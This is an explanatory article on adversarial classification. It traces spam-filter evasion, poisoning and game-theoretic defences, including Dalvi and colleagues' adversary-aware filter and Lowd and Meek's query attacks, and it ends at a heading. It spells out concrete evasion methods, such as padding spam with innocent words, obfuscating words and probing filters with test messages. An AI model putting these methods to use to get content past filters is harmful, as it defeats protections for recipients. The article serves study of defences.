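# Adversarial classification: evading classifiers and gaming decision rules

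## What it means to evade a classifier

Adversarial classification is the study of decision rules whose inputs come from people with a stake in the decision. A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past examples, that sorts inputs into classes. An email filter, for example, separates spam from legitimate mail, and a bank's fraud system separates suspicious payments from ordinary ones. Machine learning normally assumes that the inputs a classifier receives in use resemble its training data. The assumption fails when the people behind the inputs want a particular answer and can change what they submit. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) listed fields where this was already happening, including computer intrusion, fraud, web search ranking and spam, which became the main test case.

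A spam filter either flags a message or accepts it. The first filters relied on hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) reports that searching his own mail for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate messages. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules wrongly flagged more legitimate mail. After about six months of writing rules, he switched to a statistical filter trained on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate messages.

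### How a filter scores a message

Graham's method had a precedent in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998), which turned each message into a list of features, meaning measurable properties of an input. Most features were yes-or-no facts about words, such as whether the message contained the word "money". Others recorded details such as the type of internet domain the sender wrote from. A learning program then counted how often each feature occurred in past spam and how often in past legitimate mail.

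Graham worked through an example in a follow-up essay of December 2002. If "cash" appears in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 legitimate messages, it appears in 20% of spam and 0.6% of legitimate mail, making it about 33 times as common in spam. If spam and legitimate mail are equally likely to begin with, a message known only to contain "cash" has a 97.1% probability of being spam.

To combine many words, the filter multiplies such ratios together. This is legitimate only if words occur independently of one another within each class. That is plainly false of real language ("interest" and "rate" travel together), and it is why the method has the name naive Bayes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

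log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over the features, of log [P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds that the message is spam, which is positive when spam is more likely than legitimate mail and negative when it is less likely. This score is linear because each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, regardless of what else the message contains. The filter flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold.

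Suppose the full text of a message is "Valuable investment promotion". Graham published the spam probabilities of these words in his own mail, along with those of some innocent words. The last column below converts the probabilities to log-odds, using natural logarithms. The example ignores message headers and, like Graham's filter, treats spam and legitimate mail as equally likely at the start.

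| Word | Spam probability | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| valuable | 0.823 | +1.5 |
| investment | 0.857 | +1.8 |
| promotion | 0.990 | +4.6 |
| hi | 0.117 | −2.0 |
| sorry | 0.082 | −2.4 |
| same | 0.160 | −1.7 |

The three sales words add up to 7.9, a spam probability of 0.9996. Graham flagged anything above 0.9, which is 2.2 on this scale, so the filter flags the message. If the sender instead writes "Hi, sorry, same valuable investment promotion", the score drops to 1.8 and the probability to 0.86, and the filter accepts the message even though it contains the same sales pitch.

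Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In email, a false negative is a spam that the filter accepts, which wastes a few seconds, and a false positive is a legitimate message that it flags, which may lose someone a job offer. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, expressed this imbalance as a number λ. If flagging a legitimate message is λ times as bad as accepting a spam, the filter should flag a message only when the probability that it is spam exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They suggested a λ of 9 for a system that returns blocked mail to the sender with a request to send it again, and 999 for one that deletes it, which gives the same 99.9% threshold that Sahami and colleagues used.

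On their test collection of 2,893 messages, the filter at λ = 999 beat having no filter only when it used exactly 300 word features, and there it caught about 63% of the spam. At other settings, the harm from blocking a few good messages outweighed the benefit of catching spam. The authors concluded that the filter was not viable where blocked mail is deleted.

Setting a high threshold to avoid false positives also makes evasion easier. A threshold of 999 to 1 is 6.9 on the log-odds scale. The sample message scores 7.9, so adding the single word "hi" would bring it below the threshold.

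### The arms race before 2004

Spammers quickly found both ways to beat a linear score, removing the contributions of suspicious words and adding those of innocent ones. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote POPFile, a free program that sorted mail with naive Bayes, gave one of the best first-hand accounts in a January 2003 talk. *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) catalogued the tricks that had turned up in real spam and gave a fix for each where one existed.

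Many of the tricks relied on differences between what a program reads and what a person sees on the screen. Spammers split "millionaire" with an invisible HTML comment, so POPFile stripped out comments. They wrote random words in white on a white background, so POPFile began to track both colours. They spaced words out as "M O R T G A G E", so POPFile merged the letters again. One sender cut the text into vertical strips and laid them side by side in a table, so that the reader saw sentences while the source held only fragments. Graham-Cumming had no good countermeasure yet for messages that a Javascript program assembled on opening. Tom Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* described the same pattern of trick and response over a longer period. Filters first checked headers, then scanned the body for words such as "viagra". Spammers responded by writing "v.ia.g.ra", and some filters then removed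 the punctuation and counted its presence as further evidence of spam.

That last step matters because hiding a word often backfired against a filter that kept learning. A year after his first essay, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that his filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998. Much of his legitimate mail was about spam and mentioned the drug, so the gap would have been smaller for most people. Legitimate senders don't write "V1agra", so the misspelling helps a spammer only until the filter has seen examples of it. After that, it is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

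Adding innocent words was more promising, but the result depended on which words were added. Graham found random dictionary words useless against his own filter, since most had never occurred in his mail and so counted as roughly neutral. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu tested the idea on two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. They took one very short spam that both filters caught, added between 10 and 400 words, and generated 1,000 versions at each length. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes accepted 943 versions and marked the other 57 "unsure". With 100 random dictionary words, it accepted none and marked 978 "unsure", and with 400 it accepted 858. After training on the original spam, SpamBayes still accepted 735 of the versions with 100 common words. CRM114 caught every version in every test. Because Wittel and Wu used only one source message, their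 tests show that the attack can work but give little indication of how often it would.

The best words for getting spam past a filter are those peculiar to the recipient. In the mailing-list exchange *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported looking at the uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web and finding that his filter treated around 40% of them as purely innocent. He traced the weakness to the filter's naive assumption, which leads it to credit a good word wherever it appears. Another post in the exchange described a less demanding version, very rarely seen, in which the spam arrives as a reply quoting something the recipient had posted in public. The writer pointed out that even this takes far more resources than sending one identical message to millions of addresses.

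Accounts differ on whether spammers or filters were winning. Graham claimed in August 2003 that his filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. Yerazunis (2004), in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy*, called Bayesian filters the standard tool and said they fell short only in the last tenth of a percent of accuracy. Dalvi and colleagues wrote that spammers had soon learned to fool such classifiers and that keeping them working took constant manual repair. These accounts can both be true, because Graham's figures come from a filter trained on the mail of one programmer, whom a spammer has little reason to study. Wittel and Wu noted that a filter shared by a whole organisation is a better target. The repairs also continued. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that machine learning had degenerated into the "cat and mouse game" that filter authors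 thought they had escaped.

### Evasion, poisoning and drift

All of these tricks are evasion, in which the sender changes an input at decision time so that a fixed classifier accepts it. Poisoning, by contrast, is tampering with the data the classifier learns from. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same distinction, placing poisoning at the training stage and evasion after deployment.

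In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues describe an attack meant to make users switch off their spam filter, which doesn't require the attack messages to get past it. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary English words and expects the victim to label them as spam. When the filter next retrains, it gives those words a high spam score and begins to flag legitimate mail. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, SpamBayes became so unreliable that most users would gain nothing from keeping it.

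Drift is change in the data that would happen whatever classifier was in use. Fawcett recounts that in April 2003, sellers of playing cards depicting "Iraq's Most Wanted" flooded inboxes with advertisements, and words that had been weak evidence of spam briefly became strong evidence. The proportion of spam also varies. In one month of messages that Fawcett examined, it ranged from 32% to 90% by day. A filter can handle much of this by retraining on recent mail. Evasion is harder to handle because the change depends on the filter. The card sellers would have sent the same advertisements under any filter, but spammers write "v.ia.g.ra" to get past filters that detect "viagra". Dalvi and colleagues objected that existing methods for drifting data let the source of the data change over time but not in response to the classifier.

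### Costs, best responses and games

A spammer could get past almost any filter by sending a note about the weather, but the note would sell nothing. Manipulation cost is what a manipulator spends, or loses in usefulness, by presenting one input instead of another. For spammers, the lost usefulness is usually the larger part. Graham expected spammers to respond to filters by sending a line of neutral text and a link, and by August 2003 he was regularly receiving such messages. He took them as a good sign, because each extra step between the reader and the sales pitch lowers the response rate.

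A manipulator's best response to a classifier is the change with the greatest benefit minus cost. If a message is flagged, the sender finds the lowest-cost version the filter would accept and sends it if acceptance is worth more than that cost. In the scored example, adding "hi", "sorry" and "same" has almost no cost. Deleting "promotion" would lose some sales and still leave the score at 3.3, above Graham's threshold, so the additions are the better move. If no accepted version is worth its cost, the best response is to change nothing. The benefit can also shrink. Graham cited a spammer who charged $22,000 to mail 250 million addresses, and calculated that the service would be worth $220 if responses fell a hundredfold.

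Once the classifier's designer also anticipates these responses, the situation is a game. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the safe strategy is to minimise one's worst-case loss (minimax). Spam filtering is only roughly zero-sum, because blocking a legitimate email hurts the recipient without benefiting the spammer.

In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

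In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing that choice. Someone who releases a filter that anyone can download is the leader. Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, imagined spammers adjusting a message on their own computers until it passed a copy of the filter. He favoured training a separate filter for each user, partly because spammers would then need a test mailing for every adjustment.

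Dalvi and colleagues published the first formal game of this kind in 2004, and many others have followed, for problems well outside email. The games differ in who manipulates and why. A spammer wants the filter to be wrong, whereas a loan applicant who knows the lender's formula may only want a loan, and may even deserve one. The games also differ in how they limit manipulation. A model can penalize every altered word or allow any change up to a fixed limit without penalty, and the best response to the same classifier will differ accordingly. Finally, they differ in what each player knows when choosing. Graham's spammer with a copy of the filter can work out the edit with the lowest penalty before sending anything, while one who faces thousands of privately trained filters has to send mail and guess from the replies.

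## The 2004 spam filter that anticipates the spammer

Dalvi and colleagues at the University of Washington began with an ordinary naive Bayes filter. They worked out how a spammer would best disguise messages to get past it, then built a second filter designed to catch mail disguised that way.

### The two players

A message is a list x of feature values with a true class y, spam or legitimate. The spammer can replace a spam message x with another version, A(x). Legitimate senders change nothing, so A(x) = x for their mail. The filter receives only the version that arrives and returns a decision C(A(x)), flagged or accepted. Each player wants the highest average payoff over all mail:

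Filter's payoff = the sum, over all x and y, of P(x, y) × [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − the sum of V_i over the features measured]

Spammer's payoff = the sum, over all x and y, of P(x, y) × [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

U_C and U_A are the values of each combination of decision and true class to the classifier and the adversary, respectively. V_i is the cost of measuring feature i. This cost is close to zero for email, so the experiments did not test this part of the model. It would matter in counter-terrorism, where collecting one feature may take staff and expensive equipment.

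W is the manipulation cost, the sum of a separate cost for each feature changed. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it can't represent interactions between changes. For example, removing one of two sales phrases may do little harm to a message, but removing both would leave it without a sales pitch.

In the experiments, the spammer gained 20 for each spam that the filter accepted and nothing otherwise. The filter gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for accepting a spam, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for flagging a legitimate message. These payoffs are not zero-sum, although Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues later grouped the model with zero-sum games in *Strategic Classification* (2015).

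### Why the authors did not look for an equilibrium

The textbook approach to a game with two players and two payoffs is to look for a Nash equilibrium. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists in a special case, where every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. An algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. Even then, both players need to know the exact probability of every possible message, and neither will.

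In general, there are too many strategies to feasibly compute an equilibrium. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n possible messages, and a filter can flag or accept each one, so there are 2^(2^n) possible filters. Five features allow more than four billion filters. In the worst case, the best methods known in 2004 for finding an equilibrium took time exponential in the number of strategies.

Dalvi and colleagues also objected that an equilibrium strategy presumes an opponent who plays optimally, which they thought highly unrealistic for spam, and that the theory gives no guidance when the opponent doesn't. They instead followed the order in which events tend to happen, where someone deploys an ordinary filter, the spammer adapts to it, and the filter's designer adapts to the spammer. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call this a "forward myopic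 version" of the game, because each side responds to the other's last move without looking further ahead. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, object that each player adapts only once. They analyze a different game, and in its equilibria the defender has to choose between classifiers at random.

The 2004 model rests on five assumptions:

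1. Both sides know all the relevant quantities, including each other's payoffs and costs and the naive Bayes model that the filter learned.
2. The spammer believes that the filter is that ordinary naive Bayes model and takes no account of disguised mail.
3. The designer believes that the spammer makes the best possible changes against the ordinary model.
4. Nobody has tampered with the training data, so it shows what spam looks like before any disguise.
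5. Every change costs something, and changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it by way of some third value.

The assumption of clean training data excludes poisoning. It is also harder to satisfy than it sounds, because spam collected after filters came into use may already be disguised to evade them. The designer also assumes that the spammer makes the best possible changes, which brings back some of the assumption of optimal play that the authors disliked in equilibrium theory.

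### The cheapest disguise

The ordinary filter uses the log-odds score described earlier, with a threshold that follows from its payoffs. It flags a message when

P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x) > [U_C(accept, legitimate) − U_C(flag, legitimate)] / [U_C(flag, spam) − U_C(accept, spam)]

With a penalty of 10 for flagging legitimate mail, the right-hand side is (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, so the filter flags a message once it is at least 85% likely to be spam. Penalties of 100 and 1,000 raise the required odds to 50.5 and 500.5.

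The amount by which a message's log-odds exceed the logarithm of that threshold is its gap. For a flagged message, the spammer wants the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap. Each possible change has a gain, which is how far it lowers the score, and a cost. The problem is then:

minimise the total cost of the chosen changes, subject to total gain ≥ gap and at most one new value per feature

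Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage of the message. The spammer uses it only if its cost is less than the utility gained by having the message accepted instead of flagged. That gain is 20 in the experiments.

Suppose the gap is 3 and the spammer can add any of three words. Word A lowers the score by 2 at a cost of 3, and words B and C each lower it by 1.5 at a cost of 2. A spammer who starts with the largest reduction adds A, which leaves a gap of 1, and then adds B, for a total cost of 5. Adding B and C instead closes the gap exactly, at a total cost of 4.

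This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a traveller with a bag of limited size chooses the most valuable set of items that fits. The spammer has to reach a target instead of staying within a limit, but the difficulty is the same. Items can't be split, so the best set depends on how they fit together, and no simple ranking is reliable. Ranking by gain per unit of cost would have found the right answer above, because B and C give 0.75 per unit and A gives 0.67. But with a gap of 2, it again picks B and then C, at a total cost of 4, when A alone would close the gap for 3. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly and exactly.

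Dynamic programming avoids most of the computation by rounding the scores to a fixed step and solving each smaller version of the problem only once. The table below shows the results for the example in steps of 0.5. Each entry is the minimum cost of reducing the score by at least the amount in the column heading, using only the words in that row.

| Words available | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
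|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | impossible | impossible |
| A, B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

To fill in the bottom right entry, the algorithm compares the cost with and without C. Without C, the cost is 5, taken from the row above. With C, the cost is 4: 2 for C itself and 2 for covering the remaining 1.5 of the gap with A and B, also taken from the row above. Each entry needs only one such comparison, so the amount of computation grows with the number of steps in the gap times the number of possible feature values. Using finer steps can bring the answer as close to the exact optimum as desired.

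The spammer can also rule out hopeless messages without running the algorithm. In the example, no word lowers the score by more than 0.75 per unit of cost. If delivery were worth only 3, the spammer could justify lowering the score by at most 2.25. That would be too little to get the message past the filter, so the spammer would send it unchanged.

### The filter's reply

The designer now has a forecast of what the spammer will do to every message. Disguise alters only one of the quantities in the naive Bayes calculation. The overall proportion of spam stays the same, and so does the probability that a legitimate sender writes a given message. What changes is the probability that a spam arrives in a given form x′:

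P_A(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every message x that the spammer would send as x′

The sum includes x′ itself only if the spammer would have left x′ unchanged, either because the ordinary filter already accepts it or because disguising it would not be worthwhile. The new filter, which Dalvi and colleagues call adversary-aware, replaces the old probability with this one and otherwise decides as before.

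In an invented example, a filter looks for only two words. "Promotion" appears in 80% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, and "syntax" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the words occur independently, and the filter flags any message whose odds of being spam exceed 5.5. Adding "syntax" lowers the spammer's utility by 1, and delivery raises it by 20.

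| Words in the message | Share of legitimate mail | Share of spam before disguise | Odds for the ordinary filter | Share of spam after disguise | Odds for the aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "promotion" only | 4.5% | 79.2% | 17.6 | 0% | 0 |
| both | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.6 | 80.0% | 160 |
| "syntax" only | 9.5% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| neither | 85.5% | 19.8% | 0.23 | 19.8% | 0.23 |

The ordinary filter flags messages that contain "promotion" but not "syntax". The spammer therefore adds "syntax" to all such spam, and the filter catches none of it. The aware filter flags messages with both words and catches 80% of the spam. It accepts messages with "promotion" alone, since a spammer who behaves as forecast would not send one. That reduces the share of legitimate mail flagged from 4.5% to 0.5%.

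For real messages, the hard part is finding every original that could have been turned into x′, because trying all possible spams would take far too long. Dalvi and colleagues shortened the search by using the fact that the spammer never makes an unnecessary change, so undoing any one of the changes that produced x′ must bring the score back above the threshold. In the three-word example, the spammer would not add all of A, B and C, because B and C were enough.

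They also proved that a spam already containing some of a disguise's changes would be turned into the same final message. If the cheapest move is to add B and C, then a spam that already contains B only needs C. The filter can therefore undo one change at a time, keep the changes that pass the test, and ignore the rest. Adding up only the originals that are a single change away gives a lower bound on the true sum, and in the experiments this bound was good enough to classify by. One reason is probably that undoing a single change can make a large difference. In the invented case, spam with "promotion" alone is 99 times as common as spam with both words.

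### Results on Ling-Spam

The main tests used Ling-Spam, a public collection that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had assembled from 2,412 messages to a moderated mailing list for linguists and 481 spams that Androutsopoulos had received. Dalvi and colleagues divided it into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They ran three kinds of attack:

- Added words: the spammer may insert words that the message lacks, at a cost of 1 each. With delivery worth 20, this allows up to 20 words.
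- Added length: the spammer inserts words but pays 0.1 per character, which allows about 200 characters.
- Synonyms: the spammer may only swap a word for one of its synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 per swap.

Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* describes inserting innocent words as one of the techniques spammers used most. When every word costs the same to add, the spammer doesn't need dynamic programming and can add the most innocent-looking words first.

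Each cell below gives the number of spams that the filter accepted, followed by the number of legitimate messages that it flagged.

| Attack and filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, ordinary filter | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Added words, ordinary filter | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Added words, aware filter | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Added length, ordinary filter | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
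| Added length, aware filter | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Synonyms, ordinary filter | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Synonyms, aware filter | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

At a penalty of 10, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spams before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. The aware filter missed 93 under the same attack. This is so close to 94 that it suggests the aware filter caught nearly all the disguised messages but still accepted the spam that needed no disguise.

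Synonym swaps were a weaker attack but harder to undo. They raised the ordinary filter's misses from 94 to 408, and the aware filter reduced these only to 164. Dalvi and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that a spammer who adds words adds much the same ones to every message, and a linguist's vocabulary stands out in a sales pitch. Synonym swaps vary with the message, so they leave less of a pattern.

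The aware filter flagged only one legitimate message, under the synonym attack at a penalty of 10. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send a suspicious message unaltered, so an unaltered message that looks suspicious is probably legitimate, as in the two-word case.

This result depends on very few errors, however. The ordinary filter flagged only two legitimate messages out of 2,412 at a penalty of 10, and one at the higher penalties. At a penalty of 1,000, the counts give the ordinary filter an average payoff of 0.54 per message on unaltered mail, against 0.89 for the aware filter under the added-words attack. The single flagged message accounts for nearly all of that difference. Accepting every message would have scored 0.67.

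*Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence that the effect is real. The researchers tested a filter based on the 2004 one on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails including 1,813 spams, against a spammer who could add at most one word. Their filter was more accurate on attacked mail than an ordinary naive Bayes filter was on unaltered mail, mainly because it flagged much less legitimate mail, and they attribute this to the same cause.

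Ling-Spam also makes the attack look easier than it would be against most people's mail. Androutsopoulos and colleagues warned that messages to a linguistics list are more topic-specific than ordinary email, so a spammer who knows the list can add words that almost never occur in spam. But the attack also works on Spambase, where Rios Insua and colleagues found that adding one word raised the share of spam that a naive Bayes filter missed from 19% to 50%.

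Dalvi and colleagues ran the same attacks on a second collection of 789 spams and 642 legitimate emails about conferences and jobs. Because more than half of this mail was spam, the attacks drove the ordinary filter's average payoff below zero. The aware filter again caught a large share of the spam. Both filters did only slightly worse on this collection when they were trained on Ling-Spam instead. Dalvi and colleagues took this as a sign that the method tolerates ordinary drift.

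### Repeated rounds

A real spammer would respond to the aware filter, so Dalvi and colleagues also simulated a longer contest on Ling-Spam, in which the spammer disguises messages by adding words. After each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes model to imitate the current filter, based on which messages it flagged and accepted, and designs the next disguises to get past this model. The filter's designer uses the same model to predict those disguises and builds the next aware filter to counter them.

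Using a naive Bayes model to stand in for the aware filter is a simplification, but the stand-in performed about as well. In every round, the aware filter clearly outperformed the naive Bayes model the spammer was attacking. The advantage was largest at a penalty of 1,000.

The filter's average payoff never settled and kept alternating between two values. The spammer adds the most innocent words available, so those words become common in spam. The next naive Bayes model, trained on that spam, no longer counts them as innocent, and the spammer switches to others. Once the original words have disappeared from spam, the following model counts them as innocent again, and the spammer goes back to them.

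Some of this may happen because the simulation trains each new model only on the latest round, without data on the words spammers were using two rounds earlier. A filter trained on several rounds at once would probably swing less. The simulation also gives the spammer only one trick. If a sender starts hiding text in vertical strips, as in Graham-Cumming's catalogue, the model has no feature for that change. Dalvi and colleagues expected that such filters would always need regular human intervention, and suggested letting people add new features in each round.

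### When the assumptions fail

In the main experiments, the designer predicts the attack perfectly and the spammer doesn't know that anyone is predicting it. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that in practice neither side would know the other's payoffs and costs, but thought each could roughly estimate them.

A wrong guess about the spammer matters because the formula for disguised spam assumes that a given message x either always turns into x′ or never does. If the designer misjudges how hard a change is for the spammer, the sum leaves out some disguises that spammers use and includes some that they don't. Naveiro and colleagues instead estimate the probability that x turns into x′. They simulate the spammer's choice many times, drawing the payoffs and beliefs at random from a plausible range, and count how often this happens.

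They then tested both versions against a spammer whose beliefs about the chance of being flagged differed from the designer's guess. When the difference was small, the two versions did about equally well, as long as the designer hadn't exaggerated the uncertainty. As the difference grew, the version with a fixed guess lost accuracy, while the probabilistic version stayed above 87% in every setting. This protection takes a lot of computing because the filter, in its basic form, must run a simulation for every original message that the spammer could have altered to produce each incoming one. The method at first worked only for two classes and for classifiers that, like naive Bayes, model how each class produces its messages. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) later removed this limit in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*.

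The more serious weakness appears when the spammer no longer believes the filter is naive. In the two-word case, the aware filter accepts every message that contains "promotion" without "syntax". A spammer who knows this can send the original sales pitch undisguised and get all of it delivered. The ordinary filter would have caught 79.2% of the same spam.

The same problem appears in the Ling-Spam counts. At a penalty of 10, the ordinary filter caught 387 of the 481 spams in their original wording, and a spammer could disguise every one of those 387 by adding words, for less than delivery was worth. The aware filter's formula therefore assigns all 387 originals a spam probability of zero, so a spammer who stopped disguising them would get them all accepted. The published results don't show this because they include no test of the aware filter on unaltered spam. A designer could catch these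 messages by flagging whatever either filter flags, but that would bring back the ordinary filter's false positives.

A filter can benefit when the spammer doesn't know how strict it is. *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, by Biggio, Fumera and Roli, uses the 2004 framework to study this uncertainty. In its example, delivery is worth 5 to the spammer, and the filter is equally likely to be lenient, in which case a disguise costing 3 would beat it, or strict, in which case it takes a disguise costing 6. A spammer who knows the filter is lenient uses the first disguise and gains 5 − 3 = 2. For a spammer who doesn't know, that disguise has an expected value of 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5, so the spammer sends the message unaltered, and even the lenient filter catches it.

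Biggio and colleagues concluded that designers should add some randomness to the filter to make it harder for spammers to predict. That works for an ordinary filter, which catches undisguised spam, but it could backfire on the 2004 filter, which treats the absence of a disguise as evidence that a message is legitimate.

Whether the method works therefore depends heavily on how much a spammer can find out. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge "unrealistic" and asked instead what an attacker could learn by sending test messages to a filter.

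## Finding a filter's weak points by sending it queries

A spammer who can't read a filter's weights can still open an account that the filter protects, send test messages to that account and see which ones arrive. Each test is a membership query, which reveals only whether the filter flags or accepts the message. Lowd and Meek asked how many queries a spammer would need to find a disguise almost as good for the spammer as the one a fully informed spammer, like the one in the 2004 model, would choose.

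### The attacker's task

The attacker starts with one flagged input, one accepted input and a known cost function. The cost measures how far an input falls short of the attacker's ideal, which for a spammer is the message with the best sales pitch. Lowd and Meek used linear costs:

cost of x = the sum, over the features, of a_i × |x_i − the ideal value of feature i|

Here a_i measures how much changing feature i by one unit hurts the attacker. Removing the product's name from an advertisement, for example, would hurt the attacker more than removing most other words.

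The lowest cost of any accepted input is the minimal adversarial cost. The attacker has to find an accepted input that costs at most k times this minimum, for some fixed k. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and with the number of digits it takes to write down the classifier and the two starting inputs, so the attacker can't try every combination of yes-or-no features. Lowd and Meek named the problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering, although the attacker needs only one such input and doesn't have to learn the whole classifier.

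How many queries an attacker needs depends on the classifier. Suppose a filter accepts only two messages, and the attacker has been given the one that suits them less. The filter flags every other message, so the attacker can find the better one only by guessing, and with 30 yes-or-no features there are over a billion candidates. By contrast, if a filter flags a message only when it meets every condition on a list, the attacker can work out the list with one query per feature. Each query is a copy of the same flagged message with one feature reversed, and the filter accepts it exactly when that feature is on the list.

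### Features that can take any value

A linear classifier multiplies each feature's value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Lowd and Meek's algorithm for linear classifiers with continuous features, which can take any numerical value, has four steps.

1. Find a feature that matters. The attacker changes the flagged input one feature at a time until it matches the accepted one. At some point the decision flips, and the feature changed last must have a non-zero weight.
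2. Approach the boundary. The attacker tries a value of that feature halfway between the flagged and accepted values, keeps the half in which the decision changes, and repeats. Each query halves the remaining distance.
3. Measure the other weights. The attacker moves the first feature one full unit further into accepted territory, then changes each other feature on its own until the filter flags the input again. A feature that needs only a small change has a large weight. This is a line search, with steps that grow until the decision flips and then shrink to locate the exact point.
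4. Go back to the ideal input and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, until the filter accepts.

In one example, a classifier has weights of 3, 1 and 2 on three features, which cost the attacker 3, 0.5 and 4 per unit to change. The attacker's ideal input scores 4 above the threshold. The attacker knows the costs but not the weights or the size of that gap, and expresses each weight as a multiple of the first.

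| Feature | True weight | Change that offsets one unit of feature 1 | Inferred weight | Cost per unit | Inferred weight per unit of cost | Cost of closing the gap with this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.17 | 8 |

Feature 2 has the smallest weight, but changing it closes the gap at the lowest cost. A change of four units is enough and costs 2. No mixture of features can do better, because lowering the score by one point costs 0.5 with feature 2, 1 with feature 1 and 2 with feature 3. The knapsack problem from the 2004 model doesn't arise, because the attacker can change feature 2 by exactly the amount needed.

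Measuring a weight very close to zero could take a great many queries. The algorithm avoids this by using the attacker's costs to work out when a weight is too small for its feature to be the best one to change, and treating such weights as zero. Each line search needs a number of queries roughly proportional to the digits of precision required, so the total stays polynomial. The attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as desired by sending more queries.

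### Features that are either present or absent

An attacker has far fewer ways to probe a spam filter that checks only whether a word is present. The attacker can't add four units of "hi", or approach the boundary gradually by adding a fraction of a word. Some features may also affect the decision only in rare combinations with others.

Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature ever changes a filter's decision is NP-complete. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. Suppose three words have weights of 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter flags any score above 14. The fourth word matters only when the others total exactly 14, which happens when the message contains the words with weights of 5 and 9 but not the word with a weight of 3. If the threshold were 13,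 the fourth word would never matter, because no combination of 3, 5 and 9 makes 13. Finding out whether the fourth word matters therefore means solving the subset-sum problem, which is hard for long lists even if all the weights are known.

The attacker can get a good disguise without settling this question, provided that every change costs the same. The algorithm starts from the accepted message and lists all the ways it differs from the ideal one. It then repeats two moves for as long as the filter still accepts the result:

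- undo a change that isn't needed
- replace two changes with one new change

The filter described earlier accepts "Hi, sorry, same valuable investment promotion" with a score of 1.8, against a threshold of 2.2. The disguise adds three words, and removing any one of them would get the message flagged. But deleting "promotion" lowers the score by 4.6, slightly more than "hi" and "sorry" do together. The algorithm can therefore replace those two additions with one deletion, giving "Same valuable investment" with a score of 1.6. The new disguise has two changes instead of three but loses part of the sales pitch, which shows the drawback of counting every change equally.

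When neither move is possible, the disguise has at most twice as many changes as the best one. To see why, suppose the score has to fall by 10 points, the best disguise makes 10 changes, and the search has stopped at 21. The best disguise lowers the score by at least 10 points, so its strongest change lowers it by at least 1. None of the attacker's 21 changes can be undone, so any 20 of them must lower the score by less than 10 points. If those 20 are split into ten pairs, at least one pair lowers the score by less than 1 point. The attacker could replace that pair with the strongest change from the best disguise, so the search would not have stopped. If the two disguises share some changes, the same argument works on the rest.

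### The Hotmail experiment

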